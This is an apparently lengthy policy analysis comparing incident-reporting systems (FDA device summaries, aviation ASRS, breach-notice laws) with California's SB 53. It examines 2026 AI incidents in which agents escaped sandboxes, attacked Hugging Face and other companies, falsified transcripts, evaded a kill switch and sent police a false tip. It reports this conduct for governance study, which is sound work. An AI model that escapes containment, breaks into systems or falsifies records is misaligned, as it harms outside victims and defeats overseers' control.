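Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device injures someone or malfunctions in certain ways. Doctors and engineers consult these reports in a public database called MAUDE. But from 1997 the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, and for most of the time while the programme ran, the public could not see these summaries.

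Shuren, who headed the FDA's device centre, counted 108 of these exemptions in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He explained that the summaries had let staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks. That was a sensible reason. A former official told KFF Health News that about 15 people had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that the work was "mind-numbing".

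In March 2019 KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that companies had put at least 1.1 million incidents into the scheme since 2016. Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue inside the body, were the starkest case. In 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and nearly 10,000 hidden ones, so a surgeon who checked the public database, MAUDE, saw fewer than one in a hundred. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had watched a stapler lock during an operation, searched the database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

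Secrecy also kept the information from people inside the government. Robert Califf, a deputy commissioner and then commissioner of the FDA between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme. In February 2019 FDA officials showed an advisory panel 476 adverse events from 2017 for one type of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs. According to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*, they did not tell the panel about nearly 12,000 reports that mesh makers had filed that year under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits. The FDA replied that those reports had too little detail to help answer the question. It later ordered that type of mesh off the market, so a regulator can sometimes act firmly on a fraction of the evidence.

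Events moved quickly after the March story:

- In May 2019 the FDA announced that it would end the programme.
- The same month, it told its advisers that companies had reported more than 56,000 stapler malfunctions from 2011 to 2018 that it had never disclosed, as described in KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.
- In June it released the old files. KFF Health News puts the number at 5.7 million reports, and ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* at more than 6 million.
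- In October 2021, with FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), it moved staplers for internal use out of the lowest-risk class, which they had shared with tongue depressors. Manufacturers now have to notify the FDA before selling a stapler and meet special safety requirements.

KFF Health News lists FDA's reclassification of surgical staplers among the effects of its journalism, while FDA's *Surgical Staplers and Staples* attributes the agency's review to a rise in reported adverse events. The two explanations overlap, because reports rose partly as secrecy ended. When manufacturers lost their exemptions, problems that had gone into private spreadsheets began to appear in MAUDE, FDA's public database. Medtronic, a leading stapler maker, publicly reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018.

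The journalists were only partly responsible for the change. The FDA had removed staplers from the scheme in February 2019, a month before the story, and an international group of reporters had already exposed hidden reports on breast implants. But the agency had held the 56,000 reports all along while keeping staplers in the lowest-risk class. Its experts already knew what the public learned in 2019, so the main difference was that people outside the agency now knew too.

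But some of the evidence had been public for years. Companies always had to report deaths in MAUDE, which listed more than 400 linked to staplers from 2011 onwards. In 2004 an FDA official, S. Lori Brown, published an article that counted 112 stapler deaths between 1994 and 2001 and mentioned the hidden programme. Staplers stayed in the lowest risk class for another 17 years. Publishing evidence can have little effect if nobody with an audience draws attention to it.

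The scheme for reporting injuries alleged in lawsuits also shows how summaries can mislead. A mesh maker could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 patients, and anyone counting entries in the database would count only one report. California's legislators will receive only anonymised and aggregated information about AI incidents each year, so they will have a similar reason to ask what each entry contains.

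### Breach notices and their measured effects

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state adopted a law that makes organisations tell people when someone has obtained their personal data without permission. Some states also require organisations to notify a state regulator. The statistical research on these laws is much better than the research on the other systems because states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

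Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used this method on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches accounted for at most 35% of known identity theft, so if the estimate applies only to theft caused by breaches, the laws cut all identity theft by about 2% or less.

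In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues explained why they had not simply counted breaches. When a law starts forcing companies to disclose breaches they would previously have kept quiet, recorded breaches increase and the problem seems to grow. The first years of AI incident reports will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

The draft also describes two ways disclosure might help. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid embarrassment and expense. Only the second resembles the political pressure that people hope AI incident reports will create, and the evidence for it is weaker.

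*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests whether customers punish a company that has lost their data. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the home-improvement chain Home Depot, which apparently learned of the theft when a journalist disclosed it. The researchers examined debit-card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. At 188 of them, customers could easily switch to a rival chain, Lowe's, which had a store within three miles. If customers were leaving because of the theft, sales at those stores should have fallen relative to the other 114, but the estimated difference was approximately zero.

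Hydari and colleagues conclude that disclosure laws may be ineffective, but this goes further than their data allow. The sales estimate is uncertain enough that sales could have fallen by about 16%. The count of customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The method would also miss any loss that affected every store equally. Still, the result suggests that customers can't be relied on to punish companies, even when the harm is to their own bank accounts. They have less reason still to leave an AI company because a model falsified a log in a laboratory.

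In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) estimated the effects of different provisions separately. He compared states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states that had similar earlier records, and measured how far the two diverged.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Organisations must notify the people affected, or people may sue | About 3–5% lower |
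| Organisations must also notify a state regulator | About 10% lower |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About 10% lower |
| Organisations must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | About 5% higher |

Notice to a regulator therefore seems to have two or three times the effect of notice to the public alone. Kesari argues that market pressure by itself is unlikely to deter breaches, and that regulators matter because they investigate and recover damages. Some attorneys general, including California's, publish the notices they receive, so his result is not evidence for secrecy. The increase in the last row is surprising, and he suggests that provisions meant to punish companies through their reputations may backfire. The increase also supports those who feared that a broad duty to report AI incidents would make the serious ones harder to find.

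Bommasani and colleagues note that California has amended its breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared. For AI, they likewise recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident and giving the agency enough authority to widen it later. SB 53 adopted the narrow definition but did not give Cal OES that authority.

### Does confidentiality bring candour?

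| System | Who reports | Volume | Who can read the reports | A change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | People who work in aviation, voluntarily | 106,087 in 2023 | Anyone, without identities | The Sterile Cockpit Rule, in part |
| NTSB investigations | Investigators, after an accident | One investigation per accident | Anyone | The creation of ASRS |
| Automated-driving order | Companies, by law | Thousands of crashes since 2021 | Anyone, with some descriptions withheld | Penalty and extra reporting for Cruise |
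| FDA alternative summaries | Manufacturers with an exemption | 481,000 in 2017 | FDA staff, and others after a request that could take two years | End of the scheme and a stricter class for staplers, after exposure |
| Breach notices | Organisations, by law | No single official count | The people affected, and in some states a regulator | Wider coverage in California |

The aviation evidence favours the first half of the hypothesis, but the two schemes differ in what they keep secret. NASA, which runs ASRS, conceals who wrote a report and publishes what happened, whereas the FDA kept the account itself secret. Anonymity is enough for a pilot who fears for her licence, because she has no reason to hide the hazard she reports. SB 53 is closer to the FDA scheme, since it exempts both the account of the incident and the company's name from public disclosure.

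ASRS also combines confidentiality with protection from fines, and its reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone. In the circular that created the system, quoted by NASA, the FAA predicted that a separate recipient would guarantee anonymity and so bring in more information. The record doesn't show how much each of these three features contributes. SB 53 offers confidentiality without the other two, because the attorney general can obtain the reports and seek penalties.

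Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting may work better for risks that reporters themselves want to reduce, or when the law offers incentives such as safe harbours. Pilots have a personal interest in reporting hazards because they could be harmed if the hazards aren't fixed. An AI company wants to know when its models escape their sandboxes, but it gains much less from the government knowing.

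Publicity does not seem to stop companies from filing reports that the law requires. Medtronic's public filings on staples rose elevenfold as the exemption ended. Publicity could still make each report less informative if a company's lawyers remove whatever might help a plaintiff, and a count of filings would not reveal this.

The second half of the hypothesis has better support. Surgical staplers stayed in the FDA's lowest-risk device class for years while only the agency could read the reports about them, and the rules changed after outsiders saw the figures. The Sterile Cockpit Rule is the main counterexample. The FAA didn't need a public outcry to adopt it, because the agency could make rules itself and nobody disputed that distracted crews were dangerous. Confidential evidence can change policy if it reaches an official who already accepts that the problem exists and has the power to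 act.

### Learning within an industry and persuading legislators

Researchers often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, as a model for AI. It is very good at what it was built to do, spreading knowledge among people who already agree about the danger. NASA's newsletter of anonymous accounts is read over 1.5 million times a year. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA staff ran 230 searches of the database on request, including 166 for the FAA, the airlines, the NTSB and NASA itself, and 12 for the media. Congress can also request a rapid analysis, but most readers of ASRS material already work in aviation.

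AI developers could use something similar. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after news of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to recheck its test records. If OpenAI had circulated an anonymous account in May of agents using a package service to reach the internet, other companies might have checked their sandboxes before July. Such an account needs to describe the fault precisely enough for an engineer to look for it, but it doesn't need to show that the model was misaligned, name the company or be newsworthy.

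Legislators who suspect that misalignment is hype need a case that someone has checked, with enough context to rule out innocent explanations, and they may have to defend their view of it against the company. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot serve as this kind of proof. NASA destroys the originals, which reassures the people who file them but leaves a sceptic no way to establish whether an account is true.

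The stapler reports persuaded people because they combined official figures, accounts from surgeons who recognised the problem, and the stories of patients such as Mark Levering. According to his family's lawsuit, Levering suffered a brain injury in 2018 after a stapler malfunctioned during liver surgery. The manufacturer, the hospital and the surgeon denied wrongdoing. Confidential and anonymous systems usually leave out patients' stories, because a story identifies the patient, the hospital and often the device.

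### Where the comparison with AI fails

Removing names from ASRS reports helps conceal who sent them because so many people report. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots alone sent 4,695 reports. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often identify the developer even with its name removed. ASRS also protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, whereas SB 53 requires a company to report its own incidents.

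The aviation bargain would also exclude many of the most important AI incidents, because the FAA's waiver does not apply to violations that involve a crime or an accident. Breaking into another company's servers would ordinarily be a crime if a person did it, so a waiver with the same terms might not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. It would work much better for near misses, such as an incident in which an agent falsified a record but did nothing more.

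AI incidents will be too rare for the statistical methods that helped researchers judge data breach laws. Romanosky and colleagues had 800 observations, from 50 states over 16 half-years, and were looking for an effect of a few per cent. With three state laws and perhaps a few reports a year, nobody could detect an effect of that size on AI incidents. Rarity is less of a problem for NTSB-style investigations, because airliner crashes are also rare and investigators can learn a great deal from one. In this respect, a public investigator is a better model for frontier AI than a confidential database, though the database is praised more often.

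AI incidents are also harder to interpret than aviation accidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database of AI failures, observes that aviation accidents share a well-defined operating context, while AI can fail in any setting. *From Incidents to Insights* gives examples from that database as different as a patrol robot that warded off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. This variety is less of a problem for frontier developers, whose serious incidents in 2026 mostly involved agents getting past security barriers. But experts who read the records of the Hugging Face attack still disagreed about what the agents wanted and how much it mattered, whereas everyone agrees that an airliner crash should not happen.

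Medical device makers also dispute the causes of malfunctions. In several lawsuits over a surgical stapler, the manufacturer argued that a surgeon had misused it or that nobody could prove a specific defect. The total of 56,000 malfunctions weakened that defence, because it is hard to blame surgeons for all of them. An AI company could more easily explain away a single incident in a year.

Researchers differ in how confident they are that lessons from other industries apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes researchers working on domestic AI safety as quite optimistic that regulators can adapt proven frameworks. It cites a 2025 study by Ortega that draws on nuclear power and aviation to design ways of reporting and investigating AI accidents and near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they run, is more cautious.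 It repeats another researcher's finding that no earlier technology supplies a complete template, but considers aviation the most informative comparison for incident reporting.

*Beyond Training* endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU AI Act should follow aviation in separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. It adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, reporting tends to be "suppressed by operators or politicised by regulators". The FDA's history suggests that a regulator may also get used to the problems reported to it. FDA staff approved the exemptions, received the reports and set the risk class, and an outside investigator would have had less reason to leave these arrangements unchanged.

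*From Incidents to Insights* finds that AI incident databases lack the investigators that aviation has. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had no legal powers and worked within limits agreed with OpenAI. The NTSB's most useful discovery about TWA 514 concerned another airline's earlier flight, which the NTSB could examine without anyone's permission.

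## What moved policymakers in 2026?

No public record links a mandatory incident report to any of the main political reactions to the AI incidents of 2026. Officials acted mostly on what OpenAI chose to publish, what Hugging Face disclosed as the victim, and what outside researchers and journalists found independently.

### The reactions and their sources

In the table, "probably" marks an inference from dates and circumstances, where nobody has stated the source.

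| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee ask OpenAI for a briefing | OpenAI's announcement |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records and stop similar tests | Press reports and both companies' announcements |
| 10 August | Members of the House ask OpenAI for details | Both companies' announcements |
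| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Probably its own investigation |
| By early September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opens a formal investigation | Probably the published accounts |
| By early September | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies call for slower development in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Probably what they saw at work, and the published incidents |
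| 9 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal write to OpenAI | METR and Redwood's report, and the press |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord on safety | No stated evidence |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into AI developers | The published incidents, and its chairman's earlier concerns |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Published accounts, and what OpenAI told the attorney general |

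In their letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the fifteen attorneys general said their account was based on public reporting (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They linked to Reuters, the BBC, Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's own post. Several of the earlier warning signs they listed came from Reuters, which had spoken to people familiar with OpenAI's training practices. One of the fifteen, Alabama's Steve Marshall, followed up with a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

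Members of Congress worked from similar material. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) based their request on what OpenAI revealed in July. The House members' August letter, which Representative Casar's office published, starts its chronology with Hugging Face's 16 July announcement.

The senators had more evidence because METR and Redwood Research had by then published their findings. Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent a six-page letter that cited the number of agents involved and their coordination, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* adds that he asked 16 detailed questions and justified the investigation by "new, disturbing evidence". He also asked for more information on the grounds that the outside researchers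 could not query the main model. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), dated the same day, relied on METR and The New York Times and complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit.

The dates suggest that publication prompted these letters. The House Democrats wrote ten days after OpenAI's announcement, and the attorneys general wrote after thirteen. The two senators wrote fourteen days after METR published. If SB 53 had required a report, it would have been due on 4 August, after the first two letters.

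OpenAI also changed its position publicly and voluntarily. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to extend the law in August 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that costlier rules could form a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had itself told Governor Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often can't. The attack embarrassed OpenAI and the new rules might have helped it commercially, so its reversal is weak evidence that the attack changed anyone's mind inside the company.

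### What legal compulsion added

Almost everything officials knew was also publicly available online. When House members asked for more information, OpenAI referred them to its presentation at a security conference, its blog post and the METR and Redwood research, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office.

Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of what the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) calls a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. By the time he sued in November, he had OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is right, about two-thirds of the cases were unknown to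 the public.

Legal compulsion brought out new evidence, but through an investigator's questions. Bonta asked them after an attack that was already public, and he received a number without the details behind it.

The lawsuit does not depend on the reporting law either. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta brought claims for unfair competition and public nuisance and asked for $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day searching its old records. The court orders Bonta wants would matter far more because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

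Suing OpenAI was a difficult choice for a California official. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's willingness to sue anyway suggests that the attack had a real political effect.

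The EU is the only place where a mandatory report might have contributed to an official response. OpenAI had notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack before the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. But the attack had been public for more than five weeks by then, the AI Office was also interested in Anthropic, and no official has said that OpenAI's notification prompted the requests.

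### Were other causes more important?

The US government had begun to change its approach before the attack. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos and its hacking ability alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to let the government test new models 30 days before release. Later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. According to OpenAI, the government also asked it to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

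The federal government imposed the export controls because of what criminals or foreign states might do with a capable model. It is not known to have done anything as forceful about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company on their own initiative. After the attack, the White House produced a voluntary accord, which CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls".

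The accord might have come about without the attack. Kahn and Forlini note that in mid-July, before OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a self-regulating industry body. The same may be true of the American talks with China. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) was already reporting plans for September talks the day after OpenAI's announcement.

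The attorneys general and the senators wrote about the Hugging Face attack and asked for records of it, so Mythos alone can't explain what moved policymakers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. Most likely, Mythos shaped federal security policy and made officials more receptive, while the attack gave investigators a specific incident to examine. This is an inference from the dates, and the two effects can't be separated cleanly.

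A senior official told Reuters that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had worried about AI companies before the attack and that the attack made the issue more urgent (Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The commission also plans to compel testimony from METR. The testimony could give officials the unpublished version of METR's report, which quotes more of the agents' reasoning. Compelling it could also make outside researchers, and the companies that invite them, more cautious in the future.

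Another possibility is that people inside the industry persuaded policymakers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation because he thought the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Lawmakers appeared to be responding to him too, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley's letter, dated the next day, cited researchers' warnings about existential threats. But Hawley's staff are unlikely to have written six pages about METR's findings overnight, so Coxon probably had more effect on how much attention the letter received than on whether Hawley sent it.

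Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. This warning was harder to dismiss as marketing than most because a swarm of agents had just attacked a company. CBS News attributes the industry's calls for a slowdown partly to concern about AI systems escaping human control. If so, the calls were one way the incidents influenced policymakers, rather than a separate cause.

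### Would a clear case persuade anyone?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, doubted in a 2024 essay that catching a model trying to escape would convince its developer to stop using it. He imagined a company whose models do most of its research and whose staff catch one doing this. Anyone who wanted to withdraw the model would be told that this was a single odd incident, that the model might only have been imitating something in its training data, and that without it the company would lose an enormous amount of useful work while its competitors carried on.

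His essay was about developers, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports his view. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to agents that were using a forbidden message board, and let the test continue. OpenAI became more careful once the attack was public. It strengthened the isolation of its tests, and in late September it delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, AP reports. It also paused some internal work on another model, Astra, though Quiroz-Gutierrez links that pause to Astra's hacking ability. It still released Astra in September. These were real sacrifices, made under heavy public pressure, but they fell well short of giving up the most capable models.

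Governments can use the same replies, but in 2026 few officials disputed that the attack had happened or suggested that it was staged. Most blamed OpenAI for carelessness. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety. Ferguson rejected the idea that agents simply "break loose" and pointed to the people who build them, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents*.

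Blaming the developer is compatible with taking misalignment seriously. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "can often take destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks, and that OpenAI knew this. He treats misalignment as a known hazard and argues that OpenAI should have contained it better. This is a good legal strategy because existing law already covers careless companies, and a court need not decide what the agents wanted.

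The carelessness explanation is less helpful to anyone who hoped the attack would slow AI development. If carelessness caused the attack, the remedy is stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring, which OpenAI had already promised. If the cause lies in how developers train increasingly capable models, stronger sandboxes may only delay the next escape. The published evidence of missing safeguards and of cheating during training supports both explanations, but officials had good reason to prefer the carelessness explanation because it gave them a defendant.

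People also drew opposite policy conclusions from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, even when they didn't dispute the facts. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the requests looked like hacking, so the company used a Chinese model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking ability.

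Some sceptics kept their position but changed their reason for it. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California had sent Newsom a letter urging him not to sign SB 1047 and calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". When Mission Local asked them about the letter after the attack, most declined to comment or did not respond. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that regulation should instead be federal, through an AI Safety Institute with authority over the kind of training he blamed for the incident. His position is reasonable, and it shows that policymakers can accept after an incident that a danger is real and still disagree about who should address it.

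Trump is the most important case for the sceptics. He has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, according to Reuters, though he also said that the government could use existing laws against companies whose AI does harm. In late September, after the Hugging Face attack and several more disclosures, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His stated priority was American dominance in AI. In Carlsmith's two-country example, a leader who doubts the danger or expects the rival to keep racing would respond this way. One break-in at an American company gives such a leader little reason to change either belief.

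Congress did not override him. AP notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed there over the years, although members of both parties agree that more safeguards are necessary. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Representative Greg Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House, but he had already been calling for AI regulation before the attack.

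Shlegeris's doubts therefore hold up fairly well against 2026, when a clear incident did not quickly produce a legal slowdown. The attack did, however, persuade officials of both parties to investigate within weeks, and some of them had the power to compel evidence. The period was also short, with less than five months between the attack and early December, whereas American legislators took more than a decade to act on the evidence about smoking.

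### What if only Cal OES had known?

Suppose that Hugging Face had never noticed the intruders, and that OpenAI had discovered the attack on 20 July, decided that SB 53 covered it, filed a report with Cal OES on 4 August and announced nothing. What would have happened next can only be inferred, but the record of who relied on which evidence makes some of those inferences fairly safe.

Without the public accounts, the House and the attorneys general would not have written their letters, since they had no other source of information. The outside investigation probably would not have happened either. OpenAI invited the researchers when the whole industry was asking what its agents had done, and a company that faces no public questions has less reason to let outsiders read its records. Without the researchers' report, Hawley and Blumenthal could not have asked about the falsified transcripts,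 and OpenAI might not have known how common the falsification was.

Other incidents might also have stayed hidden, since Anthropic and OpenAI searched their old records only after the attack became public. A confidential report would not have prompted anyone outside Cal OES to look for them unless Cal OES had chosen to circulate a warning.

Cal OES could have chosen not to share the incident report, and SB 53 gives it no power to halt a company's tests. Legislators might not have learned of the attack until 2027, from an anonymised sentence in the annual report.

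Some of the reactions would probably have happened anyway. The executive order and the export controls came before the attack, and the White House was already considering industry self-regulation. Bonta could have obtained the report and started an investigation from it, and his two claims don't require a public scandal. But he would have had less reason to spend his office's time on it and fewer published facts to check OpenAI's answers against. His counterparts in Iowa and Alabama had no access to Cal OES's files, so they would have learned nothing.

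This story is weakest in assuming that the incident would have stayed secret. OpenAI had no control over what Hugging Face published, and it would eventually have had to tell Hugging Face that its credentials were exposed. By 24 July, people familiar with OpenAI's practices were talking to Reuters. Attacks on outside victims are therefore the incidents least likely to stay secret under a confidential reporting system. The agents' message board in May is a more realistic example of something that could remain in a Cal OES file for years.

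The incidents that OpenAI had not made public offer a rough real-world comparison. There were more than 50, if the newspaper's figure of 27 is correct. No official is known to have reacted to any individual incident, though some were probably minor and Bonta's office had only recently heard of them. After he put the total in a public complaint, it appeared in news reports from California to Hanoi.

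## Which changes would make the reports better evidence, and what would they cost?

A wider definition of a reportable incident would probably improve the evidence more than any other change, because none of the best-documented misalignment incidents of 2026 clearly met California's current definition. Fuller reports and wider sharing would also help, but only with events that companies must report. Most of the proposals need new legislation, and Congress may replace the state laws before any state improves its own.

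### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including surprises, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but an incident without deception could qualify too.

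But a company would have to guess what would surprise the government. By July 2026 some OpenAI staff had known for weeks that agents were passing messages through the package service, so another message board might not have surprised them. Arnold and Llerena therefore want a regulator that can write detailed rules, adding new kinds of event and dropping those that people now understand well. New York's regulator may already have that power, but California's does not.

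In October 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more precise definition in their voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what the agencies call a "super intelligence control incident". An agent causes one by doing something significant that nobody told it to do, if this undermines the policies or safeguards its operator relies on to keep it within its task or under human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

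The agencies exclude behaviour caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions for the agent in a web page. The remaining behaviour is close to what safety researchers call misalignment. A company could apply this definition without establishing that a model deceived anyone or estimating the chance of fifty deaths, though its lawyers could still argue about what "significant" means.

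OpenAI's own proposal is narrower. *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that in August the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". The monitoring it had in mind was for breaches of another company's security, which covers the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that disables the monitoring inside the company that built it.

In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings, according to CalMatters. The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Its recommendations, which Newsom presented on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. Random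 Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.

SB 53 already uses the term "loss of control" without defining it, so the effect of Newsom's proposal depends on how legislators define it. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them.

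Industry groups objected to the cost of even the present law. The Chamber of Progress complained that SB 53 made developers spend time and resources "preparing for hypothetical risks" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). An agent that has escaped from a sandbox is not a hypothetical risk, even if it did no damage. The direct cost of reporting it also looks modest. If each report costs $50,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and a company files 80 a year, about the number of losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, the yearly total is $4 million. OpenAI says it spends that much in about eight days on searching its old records.

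### How many of the 2026 incidents would count?

The table applies the federal definition and Arnold and Llerena's test to fourteen incidents. Three are new here. In May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which went through. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an OpenAI agent ignored a "kill switch" and got past several fail-safes before staff stopped it by hand.

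| Incident | Federal control incident? | Reportable under Arnold and Llerena's test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents build a message board and reach the internet | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | Facts disputed | Facts disputed |
| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
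| Another OpenAI model regains control of the package service | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI model writes itself instructions to ignore its developer | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI agent gets past a kill switch | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 breaks into a real company | Arguable | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a booby-trapped package | Arguable | Yes |
| Anthropic research model breaks into a company | Arguable | Yes |
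| Gemini breaks into three companies | Arguable | Yes |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | Arguable | Yes |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Arguable | Yes |

The federal definition covers seven of the fourteen cases fairly clearly, and thirteen if all the arguable ones count. Arnold and Llerena's test covers thirteen. Both totals would rise by one if the independent researchers are right about RubyGems. If OpenAI's amendment required a report of each event it describes, it would clearly cover only five cases: the Hugging Face attack and the four in which Claude or Gemini models broke into companies. If it also protected public bodies, it would cover a sixth, the Medicare breach.

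The arguable cases all raise the question of which limits the definition covers. In the Claude and Gemini break-ins, the testers had left a route to the internet open by mistake, so the models did not have to break through a barrier. These cases fall outside the definition if it covers only barriers that an operator builds, but within it if the instruction to attack a fictional company counts as a policy that limits the task. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live one, and the same reasoning would cover the break-ins. NIST could settle in one sentence whether the definition includes such cases.

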